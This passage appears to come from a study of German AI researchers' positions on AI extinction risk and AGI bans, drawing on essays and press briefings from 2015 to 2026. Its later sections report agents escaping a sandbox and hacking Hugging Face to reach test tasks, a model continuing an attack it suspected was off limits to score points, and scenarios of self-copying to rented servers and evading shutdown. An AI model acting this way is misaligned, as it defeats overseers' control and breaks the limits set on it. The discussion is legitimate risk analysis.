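Someone who puts his name on a paper takes more responsibility for its content than someone who signs a 22-word statement, so this paper is the clearest evidence that Hutter took loss of control seriously and had thought about remedies. But 24 people had to agree on what they called a "short consensus paper", so Hutter may be more or less worried than the text suggests, and nobody can tell which sentences he cared about.

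Hutter did not necessarily focus on catastrophic risk elsewhere. In January 2024 he was due to speak at a parliamentary breakfast in Stuttgart with Silja Vöneky, the Freiburg law professor whose name is also on the Pause letter. University of Freiburg's *Parlamentarisches Frühstück in Stuttgart* (2024) announced a talk by Hutter on AI that optimises AI and one by Vöneky on more adaptive regulation. The announcement does not mention catastrophic risk, though either speaker could have raised it.

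Two of Hutter's co-authors, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, contributed equally to the paper and worked outside Germany. In October 2023 Brauner was at Oxford and Mindermann was at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The *Science* version also lists Brauner at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, and Mindermann at Oxford. Like the signature lists, the author list gives employers but not nationalities, so it does not show whether either man is German.

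In an August 2023 essay for *Time*, Brauner and A. Chan had already addressed the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is doing now. The headline said that AI poses "doomsday risks" but that this is no reason to ignore present harms. Bengio and colleagues cite the essay and take the same position, arguing that discrimination and a loss of control often have related causes, so work on one can help with the other. That seems right for auditing and liability, but less obviously right for research funding, because money spent on one problem can't be spent on the other.

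### Hamprecht's essay with ChatGPT

Fred Hamprecht, a professor at Heidelberg University who develops machine-learning methods for the natural sciences, endorsed the warnings in an essay but did not sign the Extinction statement. In *Schöne neue Welt* ("Brave new world"), Hamprecht (2024) warned that strong AI, his term for what others call AGI, could wipe out the human species. The essay grew out of a presentation to the university's senate and council and appeared in the university's magazine in February 2024.

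Hamprecht's essay is unusual evidence because he named ChatGPT as his co-author. He developed the argument in several conversations with the chatbot and turned it into an outline. ChatGPT then wrote most of the English text, a translation program put it into German, and editors made light changes. The exact wording is therefore weak evidence of Hamprecht's views, and some of the arguments may have come from the chatbot. But the structure was his, and he chose to put the essay before the university's leadership and publish it under his name.

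The essay's case for danger rests on the familiar argument that almost any task gives a system reason to preserve itself and gain power. A strong AI told to maximise food production or limit climate change might conclude that the most direct method was to manipulate, coerce or decimate humanity. The Extinction statement puts AI beside nuclear war, but in the essay AI is worse in one respect, because a very intelligent machine with unlimited patience might leave nobody alive. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons could destroy society as we know it but would probably leave some survivors.

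Hamprecht thought that a machine that could do what people do, but with more knowledge, at higher speed and with the ability to copy itself onto other hardware, would have enormous influence even if progress beyond the human level turned out to be slow. Many writers on superintelligence expect an AI to improve itself, become better at doing so, and quickly far surpass human ability, which is one of the most disputed assumptions in this debate. Hamprecht thought that automated AI research might speed up progress, but that the danger doesn't depend on it.

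He was more cautious about whether strong AI is possible at all. He saw no conclusive evidence that anyone could build it, and no compelling argument that they couldn't. A year earlier, he wrote, only a small part of the field had considered strong AI possible in the foreseeable future, but after the advances of 2023 the idea that it might arrive within our children's lifetimes, or our own, had become part of the scientific mainstream. He cited no survey to support this claim about researchers' views.

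Hamprecht's policy conclusions differ sharply from those of the Pause letter. He rejected a halt because if one party stops, another can continue and gain a military, economic or technological advantage. Given the existence of hostile states and criminal organisations, he considered it right to develop AI further. But he also called for worldwide talks on AI "arms control", strictly controlled efforts to prevent or at least delay an AI "explosion", and alignment research, to which he thought Heidelberg might have a duty to contribute.

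There is a gap between these positions, because every advance beyond the systems of 2023 could bring the explosion closer and the essay has no test for when further development should stop. The essay's argument against a halt also applies only to a halt by one side. If arms control is feasible, a pause by every major developer, which the Pause letter had asked for, should be feasible too. Hamprecht accepted the premise of the Extinction statement but rejected a one-sided pause and left a joint one largely unexamined.

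### A German-language forerunner from 2015

Most of these arguments had been available in German for years. On 12 November 2015, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus published *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper on the opportunities and risks of AI. The foundation was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Four of the paper's six authors worked for the foundation. The best known was Thomas Metzinger, a philosophy professor in Mainz. Another, the Basel physicist Adrian Hutter, should not be confused with Frank Hutter. None of the six listed an AI research group as an affiliation.

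The authors thought it likely that by the end of the century AI would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. They relied partly on a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts, most of whom expected human-level AI in the first half of the century. They argued that an intelligent machine could have practically any goal, and that only a tiny fraction of possible goals respect human interests. To the objection that someone could pull the plug, they replied that a superintelligence would foresee this and behave exactly as its makers wished until it had found a way to prevent it.

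Mannino and colleagues argued that expensive precautions are worthwhile even against an unlikely event if enough is at stake. The same reasoning would lead someone with a 1 per cent estimate to sign the Extinction statement. The usual objection is that it could justify spending unlimited resources on any disaster, however fanciful. Mannino and colleagues limited the principle to risks with a more than "infinitesimal" probability, but this helps less than it seems to, because people who think the whole scenario absurd will say that its probability is infinitesimal.

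Several of their recommendations resemble those of 2023. They wanted public funding for safety research, and they wanted applicants for AI grants to identify the safety aspects of their projects. They rejected a ban on all risky AI research as impracticable, because the work would quickly move to countries with lower standards. They also proposed international research on the model of CERN, so that countries would work together and there would be less of a race, whereas Hoos wanted a European laboratory that could catch up with the Americans.

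Metzinger's influence is most visible in the concern that a machine might be able to suffer, which appears in none of the later texts. He gave four conditions for this: the machine is conscious, has a model of itself, can represent its own frustrated preferences in that model, and cannot step back from what it experiences. The paper recommended that ethics committees supervise research on brain-like systems that would probably meet these conditions, much as they supervise animal experiments.

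### The reasons compared

The table sorts the reasons by type. The entries for Hutter come from the jointly written paper, and those for Hoos come from his two Humboldt Foundation interviews.

| Reason | Hoos | Hutter and co-authors | Hamprecht | Metzinger and co-authors, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | not raised | central | central | central to the long-term part |
| Misuse | autonomous weapons, loss of privacy | crime, terrorism, surveillance, warfare | deepfakes, phishing, propaganda | briefly |
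| Concentration of power | central | AI in the hands of a few powerful actors | advantage for whoever keeps developing | unequal gains from automation |
| Poor understanding of the systems | a reason for the pause | central to the research agenda | alignment still unsolved | financial algorithms that people understand less and less |
| Public investment | about 10 billion euros for a European centre | a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | a role for Heidelberg in alignment research | safety research and international cooperation |

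Misuse appears in every column, but no endorser gave it as the main reason. It is also the least controversial of the five reasons, since explaining deepfakes and phishing requires no new theory of machine behaviour.

The last row obscures a conflict between Hoos's and Hutter's positions. Hoos wanted public money to build strong AI in Europe, while Hutter and his co-authors wanted a large part of existing budgets to go into making AI safe. A "CERN for AI" could do both if it spent a third of its 10 billion euros on safety. But someone worried mainly about loss of control might oppose such a centre because it would add another competitor to the race, while someone worried mainly about two American companies would want it for that reason. Hoos and Hutter signed the same two letters, neither of which required signatories to resolve this conflict.

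Four columns are too few to show what the typical endorser in Germany thought. Sven Behnke, the Bonn roboticist, and André Platzer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology both signed the Extinction statement, but neither is known to have explained why. Platzer also supported the AI Humboldt professors' recommendations to the federal government. The version that KIT's *AI* reproduces closes with an offer to advise on matters such as how to structure AI funding, which does not explain why he would rank AI with pandemics. His field is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. Someone in that field might naturally worry about systems that nobody can check, but this is a guess from his work, and he is not known to have said so.

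The four texts differ more on whether to stop AI development than on the danger. Metzinger and his co-authors thought a ban would drive research abroad, and Hamprecht thought that whoever stopped would fall behind. Hutter and his co-authors wanted governments to be ready to halt particular systems that showed dangerous abilities. Hoos supported a six-month pause but thought it unrealistic to hold the technology back for much longer.

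## Press briefings from 2023 to 2026: the case for banning AGI research and the replies

When Holger Hoos explained his support for the Pause letter, he thought it unrealistic to hold AI back for much longer than six months. At a Science Media Center (SMC) press briefing on 1 December 2023, he went much further, saying that research aiming to create AGI today "should be banned. Full stop." In the same answer he agreed that AGI was still a long way off.

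The other three panellists were Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning at TU Darmstadt; Jessica Heesen, who leads research on media ethics and the philosophy of technology at the University of Tübingen and had already commented on the debate in writing that April; and Marcus Liwicki, who runs a machine-learning group at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. None of the four panellists expected AGI soon. The briefing came just after OpenAI had dismissed and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid rumours about a secret algorithm called Q*. In the transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) ("Is AI on the way to superintelligence?"), Hoos and his critics answer each other directly, which endorsers rarely had to do in interviews and essays.

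### Why Hoos wanted a ban

Hoos's main premise was that, however close AGI was, people were nowhere near ready to deal with it responsibly. He cited the quality of the debate, among scientists as well as the public, as evidence. He gave the example of a robot Elon Musk had talked about that could do every human job in Musk's factories, and asked how many people would still work there. Inequality, already extreme in many places, would become far worse, he said. He saw no more reason to expect the future some people imagine, in which everyone lies on the beach while machines solve climate change, than a much darker one. Even in the pleasant version, he thought, people would lose the sense of purpose they get from work.

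All of this could happen with an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted. But Hoos also talked about loss of control, which he had not mentioned in his two Humboldt Foundation interviews. He saw no technological reason why AI should not keep advancing quickly after it reached human level. Developers could build in safeguards, but intelligence is useful for getting around them, and he thought Hollywood had for once shown fairly well how this might go wrong. He did not explain why a system would try to get around its safeguards, which is what the argument about unintended goals is meant to explain.

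Journalists asked twice how a ban would work. Hoos pointed to human cloning, a comparison Kersting had introduced earlier in the briefing. Hoos said that someone who wanted to clone people in Germany would get no public money, no post at a public institution, and probably no job at a biotechnology company. In principle, he said, funders and employers could treat research aimed at AGI the same way.

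He used asteroids to argue for acting so early, saying that people should take the risk of an impact seriously before astronomers find an asteroid that will hit in three years.

Hoos also thought that little would be lost under a ban. Specialised AI systems were already extremely good at logic, and chip makers relied on them to check that their hardware worked correctly. He saw no clear advantage in packing every ability into one system, and most of the jobs people would happily leave to machines don't require AGI. This makes his proposal more reasonable than it first sounds, because if AGI would add little to what specialised tools can do, even a small risk could be reason enough not to build it.

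Some of Hoos's other worries concerned systems that already existed, so they did not support a ban on AGI research. People judge each other's intelligence partly by how well they speak, so ChatGPT's fluency led users to credit it with abilities it did not have. A few global companies were also developing influential technology behind closed doors. He proposed a fully transparent process for making models, because publishing only the finished model does not reveal what data went into it or how it will behave in an emergency.

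### Replies from Kersting, Liwicki and Heesen

Kersting did not expect to see AGI in his lifetime. He joked that ChatGPT, which had turned one the day before, still couldn't blow out a birthday candle. Most of the missing abilities he listed were ones that people find easy, such as gripping an object with the right touch or baking a pizza. Hoos also thought AGI was distant, but they differed over how far to trust that estimate. Hoos thought that very few people would completely rule out another sudden leap after the surprise of ChatGPT, while Kersting was confident that the tasks were much too difficult.

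Kersting also argued from logic that AGI can't exist if the term means a system that can solve any task, because some true statements can never be proved. But people can't prove those statements either, and Hoos's definition only required a system to match people. Kersting acknowledged that the usual definition is about tasks that humans can do.

The two men nearly agreed about whether anyone should build AGI. Kersting found the question of what intelligence is exciting but saw no point in building such a system. He suspected that Germany's ban on cloning already made building one illegal, because he saw no difference between copying a person biologically and doing it in silicon, and he wanted to know what lawyers thought. The ban, in the Embryo Protection Act, forbids creating a human embryo with the same genetic information as another human being, so it is hard to see how it could cover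 software.

Liwicki thought superintelligence was remote because of the energy AI needs. He said a question to ChatGPT already used ten times as much as a Google search, and larger models would need more. He also criticised the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman AI by 2045, which assumed that storing an exabyte of data (a billion gigabytes) would cost only about 1,000 dollars. These are reasons to expect AGI later, but they don't bear on whether research on it should be legal. They are also weaker than they look because, by the estimates in the *Science* paper that Frank Hutter co-wrote, better chips and algorithms together were making training about three and a half times more cost-effective every year.

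Heesen criticized how OpenAI talked about the problem. She said the company imagined a malicious superintelligence and conveniently supplied the tools to fight it, which she called a superb marketing gimmick. She had the impression that OpenAI ignored the field computer scientists had already built around fairness, accountability and transparency. She also disliked the phrase "human values", saying that making a lot of money is a human value and that right-wing populists have human values too. Hoos agreed that the right question about alignment was *whose* values.

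But a company can exploit a real danger. Hoos, who did not work for an AI company, gave much the same warning. The marketing theory has stayed popular in Germany, and companies do use the word "superintelligence" as a promise, as when Mark Zuckerberg offered everybody a personal one in 2025. Fersen (2026) argued in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("Mistaking a warning for advertising") that people who dismiss the whole subject as marketing are adopting the argument of those who want to speed AI up.

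Heesen also called the feared scenarios science fiction. In her example, an AI asked to find a remedy for lung cancer starts killing everyone, because without people there would be no lung cancer. She found it a complete mystery how this would work. The example combines a misunderstood goal with the power to act on it, and she did not distinguish between them. Researchers have produced misunderstood goals in the laboratory, as with the agent that ignored the coin, so her objection is much stronger against the assumption that an AI would have the power to act on such a goal. Hoos spent only a sentence or two on that assumption.

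Later in the briefing she accepted much of the concern, saying that AI systems have some autonomy and can get out of control or enter feedback loops that nobody can restrain. She saw this as a familiar matter of product safety and liability, which regulators handle with limits and tests, as they do for surgical robots. She and Hoos agreed that people could lose control of an AI system but disagreed about how bad that could be. Ordinary product law depends on manufacturers being able to withdraw a faulty product. They can withdraw a surgical robot, but they could not withdraw a system that had defeated its safeguards and that nobody could switch off.

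Kersting used the asteroid comparison against Hoos. He said that nobody discusses asteroid impacts on a par with climate change, but the open letters had led people to discuss a hypothetical AGI as if it were equally important. He feared this was becoming a smokescreen and wanted to work on current problems. He also noted that Musk had wanted a six-month pause and had his own AI system when the six months were over.

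Hoos conceded almost all of this. He agreed that worrying about asteroids was no excuse for neglecting climate change, and that there were much more urgent problems than AGI. He was worried that anyone could use generative AI to manipulate the 2024 elections, in which he thought two billion people would vote. He also conceded that the probability of AGI might, philosophically speaking, be zero, which nobody believes about asteroid impacts. He still thought it wise for some AI researchers to study the risks of AGI, just as some serious astrophysicists study asteroid impacts, but said the topic "must not dominate the public debate".

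In his closing statement, Kersting disclosed that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg language-model company. This gave him a financial reason to play down the dangers of AI, but he had spent the previous hour supporting regulation and saying that nobody should build AGI, so the investment does not seem to have dictated his views.

The panel's only important factual dispute was whether an AI system could ever become able to overpower the people trying to stop it. Hoos thought so and Heesen did not, and neither offered much evidence. They disagreed less about timing, because all the AI researchers put AGI far in the future. The dispute over priorities mostly ended when Hoos conceded that other problems were more urgent. Governments seldom introduce legal bans without public debate, but nobody asked Hoos how a subject that he thought should not dominate that debate could justify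 a ban.

### Whether a ban follows from his premises

Society's unpreparedness for AGI justifies a ban only if AGI might arrive suddenly, before anyone has finished preparing. Governments with decades to spare could instead reform taxes and schools and write safety laws, and both Hoos and Kersting thought there was plenty of time. Hoos did say, however, that a leap was possible. His wording suggests a moratorium more than a permanent prohibition, since he talked about limits that people should not cross "at present". But he gave no test for when society would be ready, so the moratorium would have no end date.

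However, the possibility of a leap makes the ban harder to design. Hoos wanted to prohibit research aimed at AGI, but a company can easily change its stated aim. Kersting had warned in the briefing against rejecting something under one name and then doing it under another. A leap could also come from people who weren't trying for one. Hoos said in 2025 that the people who train large language models usually don't know exactly what the finished system will be able to do. A workable ban would therefore need a limit that inspectors could measure. Hoos did not propose one, but the Future of Life Institute had suggested using the amount of computation in a training run for the Pause letter.

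Cloning is an imperfect precedent for the same reason. A scientist either creates a cloned embryo or doesn't, whereas developers may approach AGI by degrees. The sanctions Hoos described would also not have reached the companies leading the work. German funders and universities can refuse to support AGI research, but OpenAI needed neither, and Hoos himself had complained that the leading work was happening inside a few global companies. A country that banned AGI would also give up much more than one that banned human cloning, because no large industry ever depended on cloning people, while whoever had AGI would, as Hoos pointed out in 2025, gain enormous economic power.

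The asteroid comparison supports his case better than he claimed. Unlike an asteroid, AGI will exist only if people build it, so prevention is at least possible. His premises make a good case for precaution and for international limits on the most capable systems, but they don't establish that a German ban on a type of research would achieve much.

In October 2026, heise online's *KI-Update Deep-Dive* (2026) featured ControlAI, a non-governmental organisation that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Such a ban would permit AI that equals people, which Hoos wanted to rule out. He expected AI to progress quickly beyond human level. If he is right, a ban that starts at superintelligence might leave little time to enforce it.

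### August 2025: a sceptic about language models who still feared AGI

Hoos returned to the SMC on 13 August 2025, the week after OpenAI released GPT-5. The other speakers were Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a group on the ethics of generative AI at the University of Stuttgart, and Michael Franke, a linguist at Tübingen. In the transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) ("Are language models a path to artificial general intelligence?"), Hoos said that AGI would have to cover human intelligence in all its forms, including emotional intelligence, and that he thought existing systems were very far from that.

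His main complaint about language models was their logical reasoning. He said that a good program has to be correct, secure and efficient, and that language models had serious problems with all three. They work statistically, he argued, while proving that a program is correct takes strict rules of inference. He said specialised AI could already reason logically far better than teams of people, but he saw no way for language models ever to acquire this ability through scaling or gradual improvement.

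Franke also expected that AGI would need deep changes in approach. A small language model trained on sequences of chess moves had learned where the pieces stood and how they could move. But he said a human player could learn the moves of a newly invented piece from two or three examples, while the model would need almost complete retraining. Hagendorff was less sure, because larger models had unexpectedly become able to learn from a few examples, and he pointed out that aeroplanes fly, though not the way birds do. He called the disappointment over GPT-5 a mood swing and told journalists to look at the trend of the past three or four years. If that trend continued, he said, machine-written code would eventually be clearly better than human code.

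Hagendorff had the most faith in AI's progress of any speaker but was not the most worried. He thought that current dangers were probably too small to require state-organised safety testing, and he considered alignment a fairly successful technical enterprise, though he had no answer for systems much more intelligent than people. Hoos doubted that the technology was on course for AGI but said that if AGI became available "the day after tomorrow", it would be, to put it mildly, a catastrophe for society and the economy. He added that nobody was prepared, and his main premise from 2023 had not changed.

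He did not repeat the call for a ban. Nobody asked him about it, and he left early for another appointment, so his silence is weak evidence that he had dropped the idea. When the moderator asked whether AGI was possible, he replied that it would not surprise him, and that the more important question was whether anyone should want it.

Hagendorff also said that by August 2025 alignment was moving toward AI systems evaluating and training other AI systems, with fewer people involved. Two years earlier, Liwicki had described OpenAI's long-term plan to automate alignment research, which he considered more utopian than feasible. He had also warned that AI could drift away from human values once people no longer gave the feedback. The trend Hagendorff described was not yet the full automation Liwicki had in mind, but it was a good deal closer.

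A few weeks later Hoos warned in an interview of a possible AI bubble in the United States. According to *Disillusionment in the US*, a summary by JARA, the research alliance of RWTH Aachen and the Jülich research centre, he thought that language models and self-driving cars were failing to meet expectations and that this could endanger both stock markets and public trust. He saw the main potential of AI in systems that assist people and thought the disappointment in America was an opportunity for Europe. These views are compatible with fearing AGI, because an overvalued company can still build something dangerous. But readers who knew only this interview would hardly have guessed that Hoos had signed a statement about extinction.

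Broadcasters later became more interested in Hoos's views on losing control of AI. RWTH Aachen's list of his media appearances has 22 entries for 2025, none with a title on that subject. In 2026 two programmes had such titles, *Außer Kontrolle* ("Out of control") in March and *KI außer Kontrolle* ("AI out of control") in September. The broadcasters chose those titles, so they are better evidence of what was in the news than of any change in his views.

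### August 2026: arguing about real incidents

In July 2026 the newspaper taz reported that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During a test, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep a system off the internet. A taz commentator blamed the developers. Anthropic reported incidents of its own.

On 25 August the SMC invited Kersting along with Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg, and Jonas Geiping, who leads a safety research group in Tübingen. The transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026) ("Large language models"), is machine-generated, and the SMC warns that it contains errors, so its exact wording is less reliable than that of the two earlier transcripts.

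Geiping said the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to get at the tasks in their test. He suggested that developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for solving problems, can make the model focus more on the solution than on what is allowed. In logs from the British government's AI safety institute, a model wrote in its reasoning that its target looked like the real internet and might be off limits, but it continued the attack because it could still score points.

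When Geiping said that models were *motivated* to solve tasks, Kersting interrupted to object that models have no motivation, because motivation would imply interests of their own and some kind of self-awareness. He added that developers had turned down the safeguards in these tests and that Anthropic had explicitly told its models to try to get out. Geiping replied that people could call it an instrumental goal if they preferred, which is something a system pursues because it helps with its actual task. He thought the choice of word mattered little.

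Geiping has the stronger argument on safety. The case for taking loss of control seriously never depended on consciousness, and the Hugging Face agents took forbidden steps because these helped them reach a goal. Kersting's complaint about instructions is a good reason not to read too much into the Anthropic cases, but it applies less strongly to the Hugging Face incident, which Geiping said had surprised OpenAI itself.

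Kersting also compared the incidents to a car that drives through the wall during a crash test and hits a spectator. People would ask whether the safety precautions were adequate, he said, rather than marvel at how capable the car was. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but Geiping's account shows that the models' capabilities matter too. Six months earlier, nobody had thought that a model could break out of such a sandbox, and OpenAI may have bought a cheaper one for that reason. Earlier models could work on a problem for perhaps a few hours. The new ones could search for weaknesses for days or weeks, so a sandbox that had been strong enough for older models no longer was.

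Lauscher thought the risk came from combining a capable model with a particular use, not from greater ability alone. A few years earlier, she said, nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of software tools. She expected autonomy to keep increasing because companies could make money from it. She and Geiping both discussed loss of control in systems that companies were already using, whereas the 2023 panel had discussed it mainly as a feature of a distant AGI.

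Geiping said loss of control would look like "losing" a model on the internet. A system with access to its own server could copy itself to rented computers elsewhere, and people would no longer know where it was running. This had not happened, and he thought the coming year would show whether it could. He was not alarmed, though. He said that none of the incidents of the previous two months had caused damage, and that better monitoring could have caught the Hugging Face agents, since OpenAI had hardly been watching them.

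Kersting's views had changed less than the subject had. He wanted neither euphoria nor alarmism, and he worried that Germans talked so much about risks that Europe would lose access to the best models. He compared his compatriots to 84 million national football coaches commenting from the touchline. In 2023 he had wanted to discuss current problems instead of a hypothetical AGI, but by 2026 AI agents escaping from tests had become a current problem. He argued strongly for a German AI safety institute, independent of the companies, and cited the British one as a success. He did not repeat his forecast that AGI would not come in his lifetime.

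Three weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to steer AI research. According to Reinboth, in *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt* ("The AI bosses' strange warnings, clearly explained"), Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. Reinboth told readers not to be afraid, saying that Amodei had other reasons for his demand. The SMC asked nine researchers whether development should slow down. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Does AI research need to slow down?"; Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) includes replies from Hoos, Kersting and Geiping. According to the SMC's summary, which does not mention a ban, the researchers supported regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

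### The markers of 2023 in late 2026

A journalist at the 2023 briefing asked how anyone would recognise AGI. Hoos proposed two markers, one of which was the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Once a system passed it convincingly, he said, people should start having this kind of discussion in earnest. He cited a recent paper that found AI nowhere near passing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute conversations in which judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. The model therefore passed the version of the test that most people have in mind, but short chats with ordinary judges don't settle Liwicki's claim that an expert would always recognise a language model.

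Hoos's other marker of AGI was driving, since any 17-year-old can learn it. In 2023 he thought the self-driving experiments in San Francisco were going badly. Since then Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including San Francisco. Its cars keep to areas the company has prepared, so they fall short of Hoos's standard of a car that drives itself fully and satisfactorily. Even so, his verdict in 2025 that self-driving was failing to meet expectations fits Musk's promises better than it fits Waymo.

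Mathematics came up because of rumours about Q*, which Hoos dismissed as marketing hot air. Liwicki thought a model could do mathematics if its training data contained enough exams, and that this was not intelligence. Kersting expected people to stop regarding mathematics as a sign of intelligence once machines had mastered it, as had happened with chess. In August 2026, Geiping said that within two years reinforcement learning had turned models that could not do mathematics into models that understood it at university level. AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Liwicki's explanation can't account for this, because those proofs were not in any exam the models were trained on.

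This also counts against Hoos's 2025 claim that he saw no path from language models to rigorous reasoning. He can reply that reinforcement learning was more than gradual improvement, and that some of the new proofs are reliable because a separate program checks every step. In 2023 he said that nobody had yet sensibly combined language models with the strict logical methods he admired, and part of the later progress came from doing so. Even so, his forecast was too pessimistic about what these systems would achieve. The mistake does not weaken his argument for a ban, which rested on society being unprepared, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

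In August 2026, Kersting returned to his pizza example, saying that AI systems could explain how to bake a pizza but could not bake one because they had no oven. In 2023 he had used the example to show how hard it is to teach a machine to handle objects. This time he meant it as reassurance, since people can decide which equipment to connect to an AI system and regulate that in fairly traditional ways. The reassurance is limited because a system with internet access can quickly order things for itself, as Geiping had pointed out earlier in the same briefing.

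## Colleagues' statements and news coverage

On 3 April 2023, less than a week after the first news reports about the Pause letter, Science Media Center Germany (SMC) issued a collection of written statements for journalists called *Risiken aktueller KI-Forschung* ("Risks of current AI research"). The SMC lists Frank Hutter, a signatory in Freiburg, as a contributor. IZEW (2023), the University of Tübingen's centre for ethics in the sciences, announced that the ethicist Jessica Heesen had also contributed. Eight months later, Heesen called the feared scenarios science fiction.

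### Gasser's case against a training freeze

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) published an interview with Urs Gasser, *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), on the same day. Gasser holds TUM's chair in public policy, governance and innovative technology, and previously ran Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He began by conceding one of the letter's premises, saying that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful AI systems so that they would always be reliable, helpful, honest and harmless.

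Gasser did not think a pause would bring anyone closer to an answer. He thought that nobody could enforce one worldwide and that six months was too short to put the proposed rules into effect. He wanted developers to continue step by step and adjust the safeguards along the way. This approach works as long as people can correct their mistakes, and Gasser did not say how it would deal with a loss of control.

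He thought the letter's talk of AGI distracted people from the risks and opportunities of products that were just entering the market. He also thought its focus on successors to GPT-4 distracted them from ChatGPT, which was already spreading misinformation and bias, and its demand for a pause distracted them from tools that governments and companies could use at once. The OECD's AI principles, for example, came with more than 400 tools for putting them into practice, and the American standards institute NIST had written a 70-page guide to detecting and managing bias. He also mentioned Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system learns written principles of good conduct and can then monitor another system's output.

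The third complaint is the weakest, because FLI had asked for several of the same tools in its letter. Gasser also supported independent audits, although he warned that some AI systems change during use and that experts cannot foresee every effect on society. He wanted disadvantaged groups to have a say in the assessment.

Gasser also called for red lines around technically possible uses that society does not want, such as autonomous weapons. For everything else, he wanted risk management from development to use, with stricter requirements for more dangerous applications. He said the EU was right to take this approach in its AI Act, while the US Congress was stuck. He suggested that the letter's prominent signatories pressure American legislators instead of asking for a pause. FLI itself later campaigned for regulation, so the two sides were closer on policy than the interview's headline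 implies.

Comments by Ulrike von Luxburg, professor of the theory of machine learning at Tübingen, cast some doubt on his confidence in existing tools. At *Regulierung von KI* ("Regulating AI"), a Science Media Center press briefing on the AI Act in early June 2023, she welcomed the law and its approach of matching rules to risks. But she said that no method could meaningfully explain what a deep neural network does, either as a whole or in a single decision. She added that publishing all the code would not help, because no inspector could look at it and say that it was correct.

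Von Luxburg gave the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The bank can always say that the applicant earns too little, but the law did not specify when an explanation was good enough, who would check it, or what would happen if nobody believed it. She knew of no institution in Germany with the technical expertise and staff to check such explanations. In her closing statement, which the Science Media Center published with its summary, she asked whether the country needed a federal office for AI.

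FLI had also objected to unpredictable "black-box models". Von Luxburg did not mention extinction in her remarks on such models, and her worry about loans does not imply a view on it. But if she was right, auditing the most powerful systems would have been much harder than Gasser's comparison with car inspections suggests.

### A signatory who did not expect a pause

Ute Schmid, who holds the chair of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg, signed the Pause letter even though she thought a research halt was unachievable. Alexander Jungkunz reported this in the Nürnberger Nachrichten on 24 April 2023, under the headline *Wenn die KI Donald Trump verhaftet* ("When AI arrests Donald Trump"). She brings the number of AI professors in Germany who signed one or both of the 2023 letters from at least 11 to at least 12. Like Hoos, she is missing from the early copy of FLI's list.

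She signed because she thought it was high time for AI researchers, technology companies and many other parts of society to meet political decision-makers. She wanted them to discuss what they expected of AI in work, education, journalism and medicine, and what needed regulation. Her main fear was disinformation. She said anyone could tell a language model to produce propaganda with matching pictures, and the results could end up in the material the model draws on. She called this prospect a complete catastrophe, citing the march on the US Capitol and campaigns against vaccination.

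At the end, Schmid said she did not want to paint too black a picture, but she compared the moment to when atomic scientists discovered that their research could serve good purposes but also lead to the bomb. She saw the danger in what people do with the knowledge, whereas the Extinction statement, published five weeks later, listed AI alongside nuclear war as a threat to human survival. She also insisted that Germany keep developing AI, or it would become a customer of other countries and their corporations. Hoos had made much the same argument.

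Schmid treated the letter as a way to start a debate, and her signature did not mean she literally supported a pause.

Peter Dabrock, a theologian in Erlangen and former chair of the German Ethics Council, read the letter the same way and, as far as Jungkunz reported, did not sign it. He did not believe that the people behind it were naive enough to expect programmers to close their laptops for six months. He took it as a signal to science, industry, politics and the public to form alliances while they could still shape the technology. Like Schmid, he expected a flood of fake information. He also worried about the loss of authorship, because nobody is clearly responsible for texts written by machines, and people may forget how to write.

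### Whether the danger is real

Other colleagues rejected the warnings themselves. Matthias Kettemann is a law professor in Innsbruck and also leads a research programme at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg. At the same briefing as von Luxburg, about a week after the Extinction statement, he called talk of the extermination of humanity *Angstmacherei*, or scaremongering. He said there was currently no danger of AI killing everyone and that lawmakers should work on problems they could address, such as bias.

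Kettemann, whose expertise is in law, gave no technical reason for this. He objected to people putting hypothetical risks ahead of existing "smaller" dangers, so he accepted that the hypothetical risks would be larger if real. His phrase "as things stand" is also compatible with the Extinction statement, which gives no date.

On 30 March 2023, Georg Rehm of DFKI dismissed the Pause letter as hype on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. Another member had argued that it was time to pause and reflect when hundreds of experts were raising the alarm. Appealing to the number of experts is a poor argument, but calling the letter hype does not settle whether they were right.

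The best-known German critic of the warnings was Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia and whose work on neural networks in the 1990s influenced later language technology. In May 2023, Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?* covered comments he had made to The Guardian. He considered the fears misplaced and said of AI's progress, "You cannot stop it." He argued that one country might have very different goals from another and would therefore not take part in a moratorium.

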